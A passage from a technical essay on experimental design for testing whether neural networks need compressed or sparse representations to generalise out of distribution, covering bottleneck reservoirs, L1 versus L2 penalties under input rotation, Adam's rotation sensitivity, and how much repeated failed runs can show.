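In this comparison, removing the bottleneck also removes the only layer that gradient descent trains. Rajpal and Goodman also used one optimised set of reservoir settings in all their experiments, and it may have suited the network with a bottleneck better.

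Their results for different widths also suggest that compression was not the decisive factor. The best bottleneck had ten units. The direct readout multiplies 500 activities by a matrix to get ten predictions, and a ten-unit bottleneck followed by a linear readout can produce any such matrix, so it doesn't limit what the network can compute. Its benefit must therefore come from how training set the weights. Narrower bottlenecks, which do impose a limit, gave larger errors, and wider ones did only slightly worse than ten. The activity in the bottleneck did become roughly three-dimensional, but the layer was not narrow enough to force this.

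To extend the claim, an experimenter could first train the direct readout by gradient descent on the same data, then try a trained layer of 500 units with no compression. If both failed over a range of settings, the case for a bottleneck would be much stronger. Testing a network with trained recurrent weights and no bottleneck would show whether only fixed reservoirs need one, and training on more than three systems would show whether varied data can replace the bottleneck. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether this kind of generalisation is possible without a compressed representation.

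Showing that networks need compression would not show that they need sparsity, because a three-dimensional representation can use every unit. In one analysis of reservoir networks, performance was better when the representation as a whole predicted its own future well. Among networks that did this equally well, error was lower when single reservoir units predicted less of that future, which favours a distributed code.

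### A worked design with 30 features

The procedure is easiest to follow on a problem small enough to run on a laptop. Ng compared L1 and L2 penalties in simulations where three features mattered, but tested them only in distribution. The following design adds rotations and two distribution shifts.

Each input has 30 features, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the majority vote of the first three. The learner is logistic regression without a constant term, so it gives opposite answers to opposite inputs. It is trained with either an L1 or an L2 penalty, on either the original features or a random rotation of all 30. All four versions have 30 weights and can represent the same rules.

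As in the earlier example with four items, rotation raises the penalty on the correct rule only when the penalty is L1. If each relevant feature has a weight of 1, the L1 penalty rises from 3 to about 7.6 on average.

Each shift has its own training set:

- *Irrelevant feature.* The fourth feature agrees with the correct answer in 90% of training examples but in only 10% of test examples.
- *New combination.* Training leaves out every input whose first three features are (+1, +1, −1), and the test consists of only such inputs.

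The second training set must keep the opposite combination, (−1, −1, +1). Because the learner gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, the answer for that combination determines the correct answer for the missing one. If the set left out both combinations, the third feature alone would fit all the remaining examples, and a failure would not be evidence about the learner's bias.

With unlimited data, one can calculate the accuracy on each test without running anything.

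| Penalty | Irrelevant feature | New combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very weak, L1 or L2, either coordinates | 100% | 100% |
| Very strong L1, original coordinates | 10% | 0% |
| Very strong L2, either coordinates | 33% | 100% |

Too strong a preference for few features can cause a failure that a dense rule avoids. A very strong L1 penalty leaves only the feature that agrees with the answer most often. In the first training set that is the fourth feature, which is right 90% of the time, while each relevant feature is right 75%. In the second set it is the third feature, which gives the wrong answer for every input with the missing combination. On the second set, a very strong L2 penalty keeps all three relevant features, with weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 5. The weighted sum for the missing combination is then proportional to 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, which is positive and therefore correct.

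The top row shows that sparse weights aren't needed in principle, since the rotated learners generalise perfectly with dense ones. Their answers still depend on only three directions, so the design tests a preference for few coordinates and can't show that sparse dependence is unnecessary. The remaining question is how much data each version needs. The experimenter would try, say, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with 60 random training sets at each size. They would choose the penalty's strength using held-out data from the training distribution, and count a run as a success if it got at least 95% of the shifted inputs right.

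| Outcome | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| L1 in original coordinates succeeds with fewer examples, and the others catch up | The preference saves data but is not needed in principle |
| Only L1 in original coordinates succeeds at any size tested | These learners need the preference at these budgets |
| L1 beats L2 equally in both coordinate systems | The benefit doesn't come from sparsity along the original axes |
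| L1 is ahead by the same amount on familiar inputs | The gain is in ordinary accuracy, not specifically in OOD generalisation |
| L1 helps under one shift only | The claim holds for that shift and not the other |
| All four do equally well | The preference brings no gain worth having here |
| L2 gives different results in the two coordinate systems | The program has an error or stopped too early |

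The first outcome seems most likely, but the saving may be small. Ghosh and colleagues proved two limits for a related problem. Ignoring constants, these differ by a factor of only about 3 when three of 30 features matter, but by about 48 when three of 1,000 do. Repeating the experiment with many more irrelevant features would therefore be a more sensitive test.

Rotation also preserves information about the original axes. The inputs still lie at the corners of a cube. A method that looks for independent components could often find the cube's edges and then apply an L1 penalty along them. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* makes a similar point about real data, where a purpose-built algorithm could work out the rotation from known correlations between features. If L1 fails in rotated coordinates, then, that learner has failed to use information that is still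 in the data.

### Why the rotation control fails with Adam

L2-penalised logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so any training method that reaches it gives the same predictions, whether or not the inputs are rotated. A neural network has many sets of weights that fit the training data, and the training method affects which one the network reaches. If the method treats each axis separately, as Adam does, rotating the inputs changes the training as well as the representation.

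DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show how large this effect can be. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is bent. On the original data, Adam found a bent boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent found a straight line. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also found a straight line, and a worse one than gradient descent's. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data. They proved the effect for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and observed it for Adam itself.

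If a network generalises worse after its inputs are rotated and it is trained with Adam, the cause could be the loss of sparsity or Adam working less well along the new axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) applied random rotations to the space of all a network's weights, which leaves the set of functions it can learn unchanged. Adam then took 16% longer to train a GPT-2 language model and 96% longer to train a small vision transformer. With a fixed number of steps, the rotated network would be undertrained, and its failure could be mistaken for evidence that it needs the original axes.

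Gradient descent avoids the problem in fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights, but changing the training method also changes the bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained networks to classify digits that came with a misleading coloured patch. When the test reversed the link between patch and digit, networks trained with Adam generalised better than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Comparisons between original and rotated inputs should therefore use the same training method for both.

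DePavia and colleagues also offer a way to keep Adam. The experimenter samples many settings of the network's weights, computes the gradient at each, finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, and uses those directions as the axes for training. These axes rotate with the data, so the learned boundary does too, and the control works again. However, it no longer tests Adam's usual bias toward the original axes, so an experimenter studying that bias needs to run both versions.

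### One success and sixty failures

A single dense network that generalises under the stated shift is enough, in principle, to refute the claim that sparse, localised representations are needed, even if a thousand others failed. That network should be checked carefully, including its hidden layers, and should also pass on fresh test data, since the best of many runs may have been lucky on the original test.

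Failures prove much less. Suppose 60 dense networks all fail. If each run had a chance p of success, the probability of 60 failures would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% at p = 0.049. So at 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%, or one run in 20. The upper limit after n failures is about 3/n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 runs. This approximation is inaccurate when n is very small. Goyal and colleagues had only three runs per network in their digit test, and the exact limit after three failures is 63%.

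The limit also applies only to the learner the experimenter ran. Sixty runs that differ only in their random starting weights don't show what would happen with another learning rate, longer training or more varied data. If sparse networks succeed in all 60 runs and equally well-tuned dense ones in none, that is good evidence of a need at the given budget. No number of failures can establish a need in principle. That takes a proof covering every possible network, like the earlier one about ignoring irrelevant features.
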